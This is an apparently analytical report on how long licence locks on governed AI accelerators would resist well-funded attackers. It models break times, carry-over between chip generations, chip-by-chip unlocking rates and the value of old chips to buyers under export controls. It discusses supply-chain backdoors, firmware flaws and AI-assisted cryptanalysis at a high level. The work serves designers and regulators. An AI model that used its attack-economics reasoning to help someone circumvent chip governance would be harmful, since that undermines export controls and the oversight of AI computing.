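As far as anyone has reported, all the breaks in the table were made with little or no help from advanced AI. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) gives a reason to doubt that future attacks will take as long. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a method for creating digital signatures. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Finding and checking the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who worked with it was not an expert in the relevant mathematics.

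The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key falls from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and no product was using HAWK. Leiden University, which helped design HAWK, calls the method experimental in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

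HAWK had been open to public review for two years, but nobody knows how many hours experts spent looking for this kind of flaw, so the two years can't be compared directly with the 60 hours. Still, a small team took about a week to find a flaw that a field of specialists had not found, at a price any serious attacker could pay.

A licence for an accelerator depends on a digital signature. If an attacker could forge that signature by mathematics alone, the forgery would work on every chip that accepts that signature. A designer can reduce this risk by choosing a well-studied signature method and including a secure way to replace it.

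AI has less information to work from in a physical attack, and its ideas take longer to test. HAWK's full specification was public, whereas an attacker often has to work out a chip's design from the chip itself. The model could also test its ideas about HAWK on a computer in minutes, but testing an idea about hardware requires a chip and time on physical equipment, and sometimes destroys the chip. Gaasedelen had to build his own measuring instruments before he could break the Xbox One.

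Even in mathematics, checking can take longer than discovery. The same model spent a week finding a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it from start to finish. Success is also obvious in a physical attack, but each attempt costs more.

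Suppose an attack would take a team four years without AI, with two years for reasoning and programming and two for laboratory work. If AI makes the reasoning and programming ten times as fast, the attack takes 2.2 years, and the value left in the middle case rises from 16% to 42%. Even faster AI would add little, because the laboratory work would take two years even if the reasoning and programming took no time, leaving 46% of the value.

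Software is probably the larger danger. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every program the company tried it on, including widely used cryptographic software. The mining limiter and the 4758 both failed through software, and the PlayStation 3 failed because it used cryptography incorrectly. A governed accelerator will also have firmware, the built-in software that runs its basic functions, and an attacker who finds a flaw there may not need the laboratory.

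Designers can use the same AI models to look for flaws before a chip goes on sale, and they have the advantage of knowing the design. But the chip's permanent code has to withstand whatever models exist throughout its life, which for a chip sold in 2027 and used for six years includes the models of 2032. According to Anthropic, it took about a year for models to go from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

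### A range for T

The estimates below assume that a well-funded attacker starts on the day the chip is sold and that the designer made a serious attempt at physical security. The last column uses the middle case for the chip's life and value.

| Case | T | Closest public cases | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 year | Xbox 360, the second mining limiter, and the PlayStation 3 counted from its loss of Linux | 69% |
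| Middle | 3 years | Between confidential computing on the H100 and the PlayStation 3 counted from launch | 29% |
| High | 8 years | Xbox One, shortened for a richer attacker | 0% |

The low case of one year fits a chip with good hardware and an overlooked software flaw, but protections can fail sooner. Half the older devices with definite dates lasted three months or less, and a mechanism rushed out to meet a legal deadline could fail as quickly. A break after three months would still leave 91% of the chip's value.

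The three-year estimate for T is a judgement, since no public case involves a state attacking a well-protected accelerator. The H100 lasted two to three years without a serious defence against physical attack, which is a reason for a longer T, but secrecy, larger budgets and AI are reasons for a shorter one.

The high case is eight years, based on the assumption that a designer can match Microsoft's work on the Xbox One, whose protections lasted twelve years. The estimate is a third shorter than that because a state would try harder. The one-third reduction is a guess, but it doesn't affect the value left, because eight years is already the longest life in the previous section's estimates.

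If all three cases are equally likely, the average time to a break (T) is four years. A break at four years leaves 16% of the value, but the average value left across the three cases is 33%, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the one-year case. Extending the low case from one year to two would cut the average value left to 25%, while extending the high case from eight years to twelve would not reduce it.

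## Head starts, staggered sales and carry-over between chip generations

The estimates of T so far assume that the attacker starts from nothing on the day of the sale, that all chips in a generation are sold on the same date, and that a finished break is applied to every chip at once. In practice, early starts, late sales and reused work leave the attacker with more value than these estimates suggest, while the time needed to apply the break to each chip leaves less.

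### Work that starts before the sale

If an attack takes D years of work and begins H years before a chip's sale, the break comes T = D − H years after the sale. In the middle case for the chip (a six-year life and λ = 0.3), a three-year attack started on the day of sale leaves 29% of the value. A one-year head start raises that to 46%, and a two-year head start to 69%. But a two-year head start gains nothing for a very slow attack, such as one that takes eight years, because it still finishes just as the chip reaches the end of its life.

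Attackers can begin with what the maker publishes. VentureBeat described the encryption in Rubin, Blackwell's successor, around the time Nvidia presented the platform in January 2026. Nvidia reported Rubin's first big quarter of sales in November (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A head start of just six months would raise the 29% to 37%.

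Some public documents give much more detail than a launch announcement. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes for driver programmers which processor starts first on Hopper and Blackwell chips, and in what order the chip checks the rest of its firmware. Publishing these details also helps outside researchers find and report flaws.

Documents help an attacker with reasoning and programming, but laboratory work requires a chip. Server makers need working samples before launch to design their machines, so an attacker who stole one could start the laboratory work early too.

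The extreme case is an attacker who gets into the supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers this the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture spreads to an entire production run. The attack then works from the day the chip is sold, when the chip still has all its value. A defender can take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that such changes become harder to find as chips grow more complex.

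### Sales that last for years

T counts from each chip's own sale, so a chip sold two years into a generation's run gives the attacker the same advantage as a two-year head start.

Suppose a company sells a generation of chips evenly over two years. Each chip lasts five years and provides constant value, and an attack is ready three years after the first sale. The oldest chips then have two years left and the newest have four. The average is three years out of five, so 60% of the fleet's chip-years remain. If the company had sold every chip on the first day, only 40% would remain.

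With constant value, only the average sale date matters, as long as all the sales come before the break and every chip is still in use. If the break comes B years after the first sale, and the average chip sells s years after it, the share left is

1 − (B − s)/L.

Sales often start slowly, which makes s larger. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that Hopper launched in late 2022 but its sales took off in 2023. If the company in the example sells three-quarters of its chips in the second year, s rises from 1 to 1.25 and the share left rises from 60% to 65%. If it instead sells evenly over four years, the share is about 78%, because the fourth year's chips go on sale after the break works.

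In the middle case, if rents fall with calendar time for old and new chips alike, spreading sales over two years raises the share of value left after a break in year three from 29% to 45%. But chips sold later earn less over their lives, so the amount of money left rises by only about 17%.

Hopper has been on sale for longer than two years. According to Stan (2026), *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, Nvidia shipped its first H200s, which are Hopper chips, to China in August 2026. That was almost four years after Hopper's launch and ten months after TEE.fail was published. If TEE.fail had been a way to remove a licence, it would have been ready to use on those chips from the day they arrived.

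Older chips also keep selling after a new generation launches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that Nvidia expected Rubin to make up 20% of its data-centre revenue in Rubin's first big quarter, with the other 80% coming from Blackwell and everything else it sells to data centres.

Phone chips show the same pattern. Apple introduced its A13 chip in September 2019 and was still putting it in a new monitor in March 2022, according to a list a reader posted under MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026). When researchers published a permanent flaw in the A13 in June 2026, the oldest phones with the chip were nearly seven years old, but the monitors were at most a little over four.

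A maker that learns of a break can stop selling the design or change it. If the attacker keeps the break secret, the maker will go on selling chips that the attacker can already unlock.

### Whether a new generation fixes the old flaws

The planned-obsolescence argument holds only if each chip generation fixes the flaws of the one before. Nvidia's statements suggest that its chips do so only partly, because the company deliberately reuses security components.

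An Nvidia chip contains between 10 and 40 small processors that handle jobs such as power management and security. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) summarises a talk about them by Frans Sijstermans, an Nvidia vice president. The processors are built around a common subsystem with its own security hardware, and one set of software serves more than 30 different uses. This software includes the startup code and the "separation kernel", which keeps programs on the same processor apart.

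Reuse helps security because Nvidia can concentrate its testing on fewer parts, which an internal team tries to attack. Nvidia created this security architecture from scratch, according to *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (Zabrocki, 2025), a talk by its security staff. An attacker can therefore learn less about the architecture from other companies' chips, but whatever they do learn about it may apply to many Nvidia products.

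Nvidia sometimes redesigns important parts between generations. Ampere chips, such as the A100, start up through a chain of several processors. Hopper chips, such as the H100, replaced that chain with a dedicated security processor, which Blackwell also uses. An attacker who had mastered the A100's startup would probably have had to relearn much of it for the H100, then less to move from the H100 to Blackwell.

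Even between Hopper and Blackwell, the startup process changed somewhat. Hopper uses version 1 of the exchange that starts the verified firmware, and Blackwell uses version 2, according to *gpu*, a change to Linux's driver for Nvidia chips (Hubbard, 2026). The new version number doesn't show how much work an attacker would have to redo.

Nvidia's confidential computing feature improved between Hopper and Blackwell, but it still isn't meant to stop every physical attack. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the feature for both generations. When several chips work together, Blackwell encrypts the traffic between them, while Hopper does not. In both generations, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the feature is meant to stop. It has promised no fix for flaws that only such attacks can exploit, so those flaws could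 easily survive into the next generation.

Something similar happened with Intel's server processors. According to Intel, TEE.fail extended WireTap from one generation of its Xeon processors to the next three.

Nvidia shipped both Hopper and the newer Blackwell with the same minor flaw, though none of the evidence here shows that they share a serious one. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes a wrong setting in the startup firmware of both generations' systems. The likely harm was only a loss of service, and the severity score was 4.2 out of 10.

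Apple's chips have the clearest public record of which flaws carry over between generations and which disappear. In September 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the permanent startup code of all seven generations of Apple phone chip from the A5 to the A11. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion of the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks security flaws, concluded that only replacing the device would remove it. Anyone who had privately found the flaw in the A5 would have had an attack that kept working for six more generations.

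The next chip, the A12, fixed that flaw but introduced another, which researchers published in 2026. The A13 had the second flaw too, though an added protection made it considerably harder to exploit. Apple removed the flaw in the A14, long before it became public.

So O'Gara and colleagues' assumption is sometimes right, even for unpublished flaws, because a general improvement in security can fix them by accident. But it is too optimistic as a rule, and a designer should expect some flaws to survive and some new ones to appear.

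### Updates and fixes in silicon

A chipmaker can repair some flaws in chips it has already sold. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) describes a flaw in how five generations of AMD processors, from Zen 1 to Zen 5, check the signature on updates to their internal code. A complete fix requires new startup firmware from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update.

The owner has to install that firmware. An ordinary owner wants to, but the owner of a governed accelerator may be the attacker and can refuse. A regulator therefore needs a way to penalize refusal.

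According to AMD, a customer renting a protected virtual machine can check remotely, through the processor's signed report, that the server has AMD's fix. A licence provider could similarly renew a chip's licence only after verifying that the chip has the latest update. This works only if the update arrives before the owner uses the break, because an owner who can already run a chip without a licence does not need the provider's approval.

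If the flaw is in permanent code or circuits and no update can get around it, the maker can fix it in the next generation but not in existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible need to replace insecure chips as a disadvantage of relying on features inside them.

New chips replace old ones slowly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that an old generation remains useful for developing the most advanced models for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Adding the time to design and manufacture the successor brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the maker starts work on it. Old chips would stay useful for less demanding tasks even longer. If the maker discovered a flaw today and began a redesign at once, the flaw could still matter in the early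 2030s.

### What carry-over does to the next attack

Let c be the fraction of the work on one generation that still helps against the next. If an attack from scratch takes D years, an attack on the next generation takes (1 − c)D. For an attacker who starts on the day of the sale, carry-over shortens T to (1 − c)T.

Suppose a new chip generation launches every two years and an attack from scratch takes three years. One team attacks each generation in turn, starting on the next when it finishes the current one. The table uses the middle case for the chip's value and counts T from each generation's launch.

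| Generation | Launch | Break with c = 0 | Value left | Break with c = 0.5 | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Year 0 | Year 3 (T = 3) | 29% | Year 3 (T = 3) | 29% |
| Second | Year 2 | Year 6 (T = 4) | 16% | Year 4.5 (T = 2.5) | 37% |
| Third | Year 4 | Year 9 (T = 5) | 7% | Year 6 (T = 2) | 46% |

With no carry-over, the team falls further behind with each generation, as the planned-obsolescence argument implies, but with c = 0.5 it catches up. If the savings also compound, so that the third attack takes half as long as the second, the third attack finishes 1.25 years after launch, with 63% of the value left.

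The team falls behind only if each attack takes longer than the gap between launches, which means c must be below 1 − G/D, where G is the gap in years. This threshold is one-third in the example and rises to two-thirds if Nvidia launches a generation every year, so faster launches help against an attacker with one team.

Frequent launches help less against a state that can afford several teams. A second team could start on the second generation at its launch in year two, while the first team finishes the work that both attacks need. With c = 0.5, the second team could then break that generation in year 3.5, with 57% of its value left. Other teams could break later generations just as quickly. Even with no carry-over, separate teams would get 29% of the value of every generation, however often new ones launched.

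Nobody has measured c for accelerators, and it varies between attacks. It was close to 1 for anyone who had found Apple's first flaw early, but much lower for the same method once the A12 came out. A team keeps its equipment and experience even when its method stops working, so c is unlikely to be zero. A value of around 0.5 seems reasonable for two generations that share a security processor, and a lower value seems reasonable after a redesign like Hopper's.

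Designers can try to lower c. O'Gara and colleagues suggest protections that check and trigger one another, so that an attacker can't study each part separately. Changing one between generations might then force the attacker to redo more of the work.

### Unlocking a fleet one chip at a time

A design-wide break reaches the whole fleet almost immediately. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, proposes a chip that would be much harder to break this way. Thousands of small "security blocks" on the chip would each check the licence independently, instead of one check in a single place.

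Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's normal work, such as adding numbers or directing data, and stops that part when the block's own licence allowance runs out. The allowance is zero whenever the chip starts up. To add to it, the block generates a random number, and the licence provider returns a signed licence valid only for that number.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the surrounding circuits, then do it again on the next chip. The blocks store no secret that would unlock other chips, because they need only the provider's public key to check a signature. Each block has under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

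The main threat Petrie considers is a secret private project with $1 billion and expert staff, rather than a state. If the project unlocked only 10,000 chips, the smallest number the design is meant to protect, it would spend $100,000 on each, two and a half times Zeoli's figure for buying an H100 with its share of the server.

Even with thousands of copies of the block, a logical error in its design, a weakness in the signature method or a stolen signing key could allow an attack that works on every chip of that design. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs and signature methods on each chip, and using different keys for different batches.

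One proposed block relies on a large stored secret instead of cryptography, and its licences gradually reveal that secret. Petrie estimates that once the chip was five years old, the block would resist guessing for about another year. In the middle case, the chip would have no value left by then.

The design is still a proposal. It would need a chip company's cooperation and years of work, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate owner's chip from working. If the design did force attackers to work on each chip separately, their gain would depend heavily on how many chips they could unlock each month.

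Take a fleet of 100,000 chips, all sold on one day, with a six-year life and a break that works after three years.

| Chips unlocked per month | Chips unlocked by year six | Value left, constant | Value left, falling (λ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100,000 | 50% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 43% | 23% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 36% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 36,000 | 9% | 4% |
| 100 | 3,600 | 0.9% | 0.4% |

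At 1,000 chips a month, nearly two-thirds are still locked at the end of their lives, and the others age another year and a half on average before they are unlocked. Even if the attack takes a technician a week per chip, a state could reach this rate with about 240 technicians and equipment for all of them.

Finishing a break earlier matters more when the attacker cannot unlock the whole fleet within the chips' useful life. If the attacker unlocks m chips a year, R years of life remain when the break works, and each chip's value stays constant over those years, the gain is mR²/2 chip-years. Finishing the break a year earlier, so that R is four instead of three, raises the gain by 78%. The same extra year adds only a third for a design-wide break, which unlocks every chip at once. If the chips vary in age, the attacker can also gain more by unlocking the newest first.

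The monthly rate may rise, because people get faster at repetitive work and build machines to do it. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. The reports suggest that modifying cards in bulk can be profitable, although those workers were not defeating a security mechanism. If an attacker starts at 1,000 chips a month and doubles the rate each year, the constant-value share rises from 9% to 15%.

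A large unlocking operation is also harder to hide than a piece of software, because hundreds of technicians and a steady flow of altered chips would give inspectors and intelligence agencies more to find. The risk of detection could deter a covert attacker, though not an open one.

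## Why an old chip can still be worth breaking

Most of the estimates so far are based on what a chip would earn for a cloud company that can buy any accelerator on sale. But for a government or company under export controls, a four-year-old accelerator could be worth nearly as much as a new one, or almost nothing, depending on its intended use.

### Obsolete compared with what

The price of new chips normally limits what customers will pay for an old one, but that limit doesn't apply to a buyer who can't get new chips. To that buyer, an old chip is worth what the same work would cost on the best alternative they can get.

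To put this into the formula for remaining value, replace r(t) with

w × a(t) − c,

where w is the work the chip does in a year, a(t) is what a unit of that work would cost the buyer elsewhere, and c is the yearly running cost. For an ordinary cloud company, a(t) is the market price and nothing changes.

Suppose a year of a new chip's work costs 100 on the open market, that price falls at a rate of λ = 0.3, and running the chip costs 20 a year. After three years the work is worth 41, which leaves 21 after running costs. For a restricted buyer, the price might start at 120 and fall at a rate of 0.1. After three years the work is worth 89 to them, which leaves 69, more than three times as much as on the open market.

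The 20% premium at the start has some basis in past prices. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia could legally sell China special versions of its chips from late 2022 to October 2023. One was the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Epoch AI puts the H800's price at $30,000, which is 20% more than the H100's $25,000.

The premium on a later export version, the H20, looks even larger. It cost about $12,000 and had 15% of the H100's computing power, so buyers paid about $80,000 for the computing power of one H100. That figure overstates the premium, because the H20 also has a large, fast memory and runs finished models better than you would expect from its computing power. Still, Nvidia sold about 963,000 of them in 2024.

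### What buyers in China could get in late 2026

How fast a(t) falls depends on how quickly the restricted buyer's alternatives improve. Since January 2026, a US rule has allowed H200s and AMD's MI325Xs into China case by case. Both chips came out in 2024 and are one architectural generation behind the newest, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

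They received far fewer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. At $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips.

Chinese chips are the obvious alternative, but they are much weaker. Based on Nvidia's and Huawei's public plans, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best US chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projects that the gap will reach seventeen times by 2027. The software for Chinese chips is also worse. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

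Huawei is also limited in how many chips it can make, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computation per gigabyte to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Even with that narrower gap, an old Nvidia chip would still be hard to replace in China in 2028.

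Smuggling gives more direct evidence that restricted buyers want old chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite the controls. The A100 design was four years old by then. Trade records suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

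These chips can be useful even when they aren't the newest. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their previous daily level because demand overwhelmed its servers. More H200s would have helped Zhipu serve those customers.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent newer chips abroad, which Epoch AI describes as generally permitted under the export controls then in force. This option limited what the company would pay to unlock an old chip at home. A new rule that took effect on 19 November should stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the controls, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office.

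According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for some US-owned customers. If the rule works, it will make old chips inside China more valuable, which will increase the reward for breaking any governed accelerators already there.

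In 2026 even unrestricted buyers could not get all the chips they wanted. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. The market price of an old chip was therefore unusually close to its value to a restricted buyer. If supply catches up, the market price will fall, but restricted buyers will benefit only if some of the new chips reach them.

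Nobody publishes a value of λ for restricted buyers. Huawei's growing output and occasional US licences should push it above zero, and 0.1 seems a reasonable guess. At that rate, a chip with a six-year life keeps 60% of its value after two years and 27% after four, compared with 46% and 16% in the middle case for the open market.

### A fixed capability needs fewer chips every year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so each year an old chip can do more of the work needed to reach a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found this computation falling by a factor of two to six a year, with a central estimate close to three.

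*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022. With a threefold improvement each year, it would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

For an attacker with N chips who wants a model that takes K chips to train today, the wait until the fleet is large enough is

ln(K/N) / ln(a) years,

where a is the yearly improvement factor. Suppose the model takes 100,000 chips today and the attacker has 10,000.

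| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 1.0 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is a more recent attempt to measure this directly, and the last row uses its median. Its estimates run from 2 to 400 times a year, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The exact rate matters little here, because progress would have to slow to about 1.5 times a year before chips with a six-year life reached the end of that life first.

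A more serious doubt is whether a small fleet gets the full benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could explain most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scales, so someone whose computing power stays the same may gain less than the usual estimates imply. The lower end of the range is therefore the safer guess for an attacker with an ageing fleet.

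The attacker may not need to train a model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. If this continues, someone who unlocks chips in 2030 will be able to run much better models than any available in 2026. Running them may also take less hardware, since the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI.

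But as capabilities come to need fewer chips, breaking governed chips also becomes less necessary. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 after four years. A determined group might find that many without unlocking anything, because by Epoch AI's figures Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, and none of them needs a licence to run. In that case the break is worth only what it saves the group in buying or smuggling other chips. The break's lower value doesn't make the designer any safer, because the group gets the capability either way.

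### How much time a barrier buys

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) sets out a general framework based on falling costs. In it, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, even if the policy meant to stop them stays the same.

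Export controls and similar barriers raise the cost of reproducing a capability, so they mainly affect actors who are close to finding it worthwhile, and they delay those actors for a limited time. Suppose a capability is worth $100 million to some group and costs $1 billion to reproduce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in hardware per dollar. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 a year and reaches $100 million after 1.7 years, at which point the group will want the capability.

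A chip lock that doubles the cost delays that date by six months, and one that multiplies the cost by ten delays it by 1.7 years. The delay in years is the logarithm of the factor by which the lock raises the cost, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year. Making a lock much more expensive to break therefore delays a fixed goal by surprisingly little.

Sytsma argues that governments can extend the period with forms of enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. A built-in licence would fit this better than on-site inspections, at least until someone finds a break that works on every chip of that design. He recommends using the time to control whatever else an actor needs to cause harm with the capability. For a biological weapon, that might include laboratory materials, which may stay scarce after the models have become easy to get.

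### A fleet's shrinking share of the world's computation

For an attacker who wants to keep up with the leading developers, the important trend is the growth in everyone else's computing power. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If a fleet has 10% of the total and doesn't grow, its share after three years is

10% / 2.6³ = 0.57%.

If growth slowed to one doubling every ten months, the share would be 0.8%. The starting figure is realistic for a large country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, counting chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

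The share falls even faster for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI found that capacity for this work grew 4.6 times in a year. After three years at that rate, the 10% share would fall to about 0.1%.

Leading developers' computing power has also grown faster than the total. OpenAI's rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that growth continued, a fleet that could match today's largest training run could do less than 1% of the computation in the largest run three years later.

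Growth could slow. Epoch AI notes that the computing power companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5 times a year from 2024. If total computing power grew only 1.5 times a year, the fleet that starts with 10% of it would still have 3% after three years.

Better algorithms don't help with this goal, because competitors use them too. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an unchanged fleet can do after three years what would have taken 27 such fleets at the start. But over the same three years, the world's effective computing power, counting both chips and algorithms, grows about 475 times.

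### Putting the goal into the formula

An attacker's goal therefore determines what should replace r(t). The table uses a six-year life and no discounting.

| Attacker's goal | What to use for r(t) | Value left after 2 years | Value left after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with the world's computing power | Divide by 2.6 each year (λ = 0.96) | 15% | 2% |
| Earn money on the open market | λ = 0.3 | 46% | 16% |
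| Do useful work without access to newer chips | λ = 0.1 | 60% | 27% |
| Keep using a fixed capability | Constant | 67% | 33% |
| Train one model to a fixed capability | A single benefit when training succeeds | 100% | 100% |

For the first goal, r(t) is proportional to the fleet's share of the world's computing power. This probably overstates the value of old chips, since a country with 0.6% of that power may have no chance of keeping up.

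A constant r(t) is a compromise for an attacker who wants to keep using a fixed capability, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. Each chip does more of this work every year as models become more efficient, but the extra work is probably worth less than the initial work, so the two effects could roughly cancel.

The last goal doesn't fit the integral, because all the benefit comes at once. The attacker needs both a working break and enough chips before training can start, so the benefit arrives at the later of T and the waiting time calculated above, plus the training time. With 10,000 chips and a threefold yearly improvement, the attacker in the earlier example already has to wait 2.1 years, so a lock that holds for two years causes no delay. One that holds for four years delays them by 1.9 years, which lowers the benefit's value by about 16% at a discount rate of 9.33%. To stop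 them entirely, a lock has to last until the chips can no longer finish the training.

Most states have more than one goal and can move a chip to a different job as it ages, so r(t) should be the value of the best use available that year. Suppose a new chip is worth 100 a year for keeping up with the leaders, and this value falls by a factor of 2.6 annually. Suppose the chip is also worth a constant 20 a year for some fixed military task. The owner switches it to the military task after about 1.7 years. A break after four years leaves 24% of the total value, compared with 2% if keeping up were the only use.

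### When a state accepts a loss

A state can keep running a chip after it earns less than its electricity and space cost. At Zeoli's running cost of $0.41 an hour, keeping 10,000 A100s on all year costs about $36 million, which many governments could afford even if the chips earned nothing. L then depends on how long the chips and their software keep working, and it could exceed the economic life by years. If the chips are equally valuable each year and last ten years instead of six, 60% of their total value remains after a four-year attack and 20% after an eight-year one.

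A government that wanted 10,000 chips for a weapons programme might fund the $1 billion attack that Petrie considers, even though the chips could not earn that much at market prices.

China has already put strategy ahead of cheap computing power, but in a way that reduces demand for American chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes how the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August while China pursued chipmaking independence. Each company apparently had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. A government that restricts legal imports to help its own chipmakers may also discourage companies from relying on unlocked foreign chips. It could still want them for its own agencies, which need not make a profit.

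## A worked estimate, and the protection time it implies

Suppose an attacker holds 100,000 governed accelerators that cost $30,000 each and wants only the money they can earn. Each chip is worth what it cost over its life, so the fleet is worth $3 billion. The yearly value falls at a rate of λ = 0.3. The attack costs $1 billion, the budget that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes for a secret private project, and it produces a break that works on every chip at no further cost.

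To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the attack begins on the day the chips are sold and always succeeds, and we apply no discounting. The table shows what the break is worth in billions of dollars, before subtracting the cost of the attack.

| Break after | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.69 | 2.07 |
| 2 years | 0.72 | 1.38 |
| 3 years | 0 | 0.87 |
| 4 years | 0 | 0.49 |

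If the break takes two years, the attacker makes about $380 million if the chips depreciate over six years and loses about $280 million if they depreciate over three. Whether a two-year attack is profitable therefore depends on the disputed depreciation period. A one-year attack makes money under either assumption, and a three-year attack loses money under both.

The three-year column slightly overstates the value left for the attacker. It assumes that a new chip is worth the $30,000 buyers paid, so a chip with a shorter life must earn more each year. A three-year chip would have to earn about $15,200 a year initially, compared with $10,800 for a six-year chip. If Burry is right, buyers may instead have overpaid for chips that initially earn $10,800 a year and stop earning after three years. A fleet of those chips would be worth only $2.1 billion new, and a break after two years would be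 worth $0.51 billion.

### How long the protection has to last

A designer can turn the calculation round and ask when the break becomes worth less than it cost. Let C be the cost of the attack and V₀ the fleet's total value. Setting the value left equal to C and solving for the date gives

T* = −ln[e^(−λL) + (C/V₀)(1 − e^(−λL))] / λ.

Here C/V₀ is one-third. With a six-year life, the expression in square brackets is 0.165 + 0.278 = 0.443, and T* is 2.7 years. With a three-year life, T* is 1.7 years. The depreciation dispute therefore matters for attacks on this fleet that take between 1.7 and 2.7 years.

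| Chips held by the attacker | Total value | T* if L = 3 | T* if L = 6 | T* if L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $0.9 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | $1.5 billion | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 300,000 | $9 billion | 2.5 years | 4.5 years | 5.5 years |
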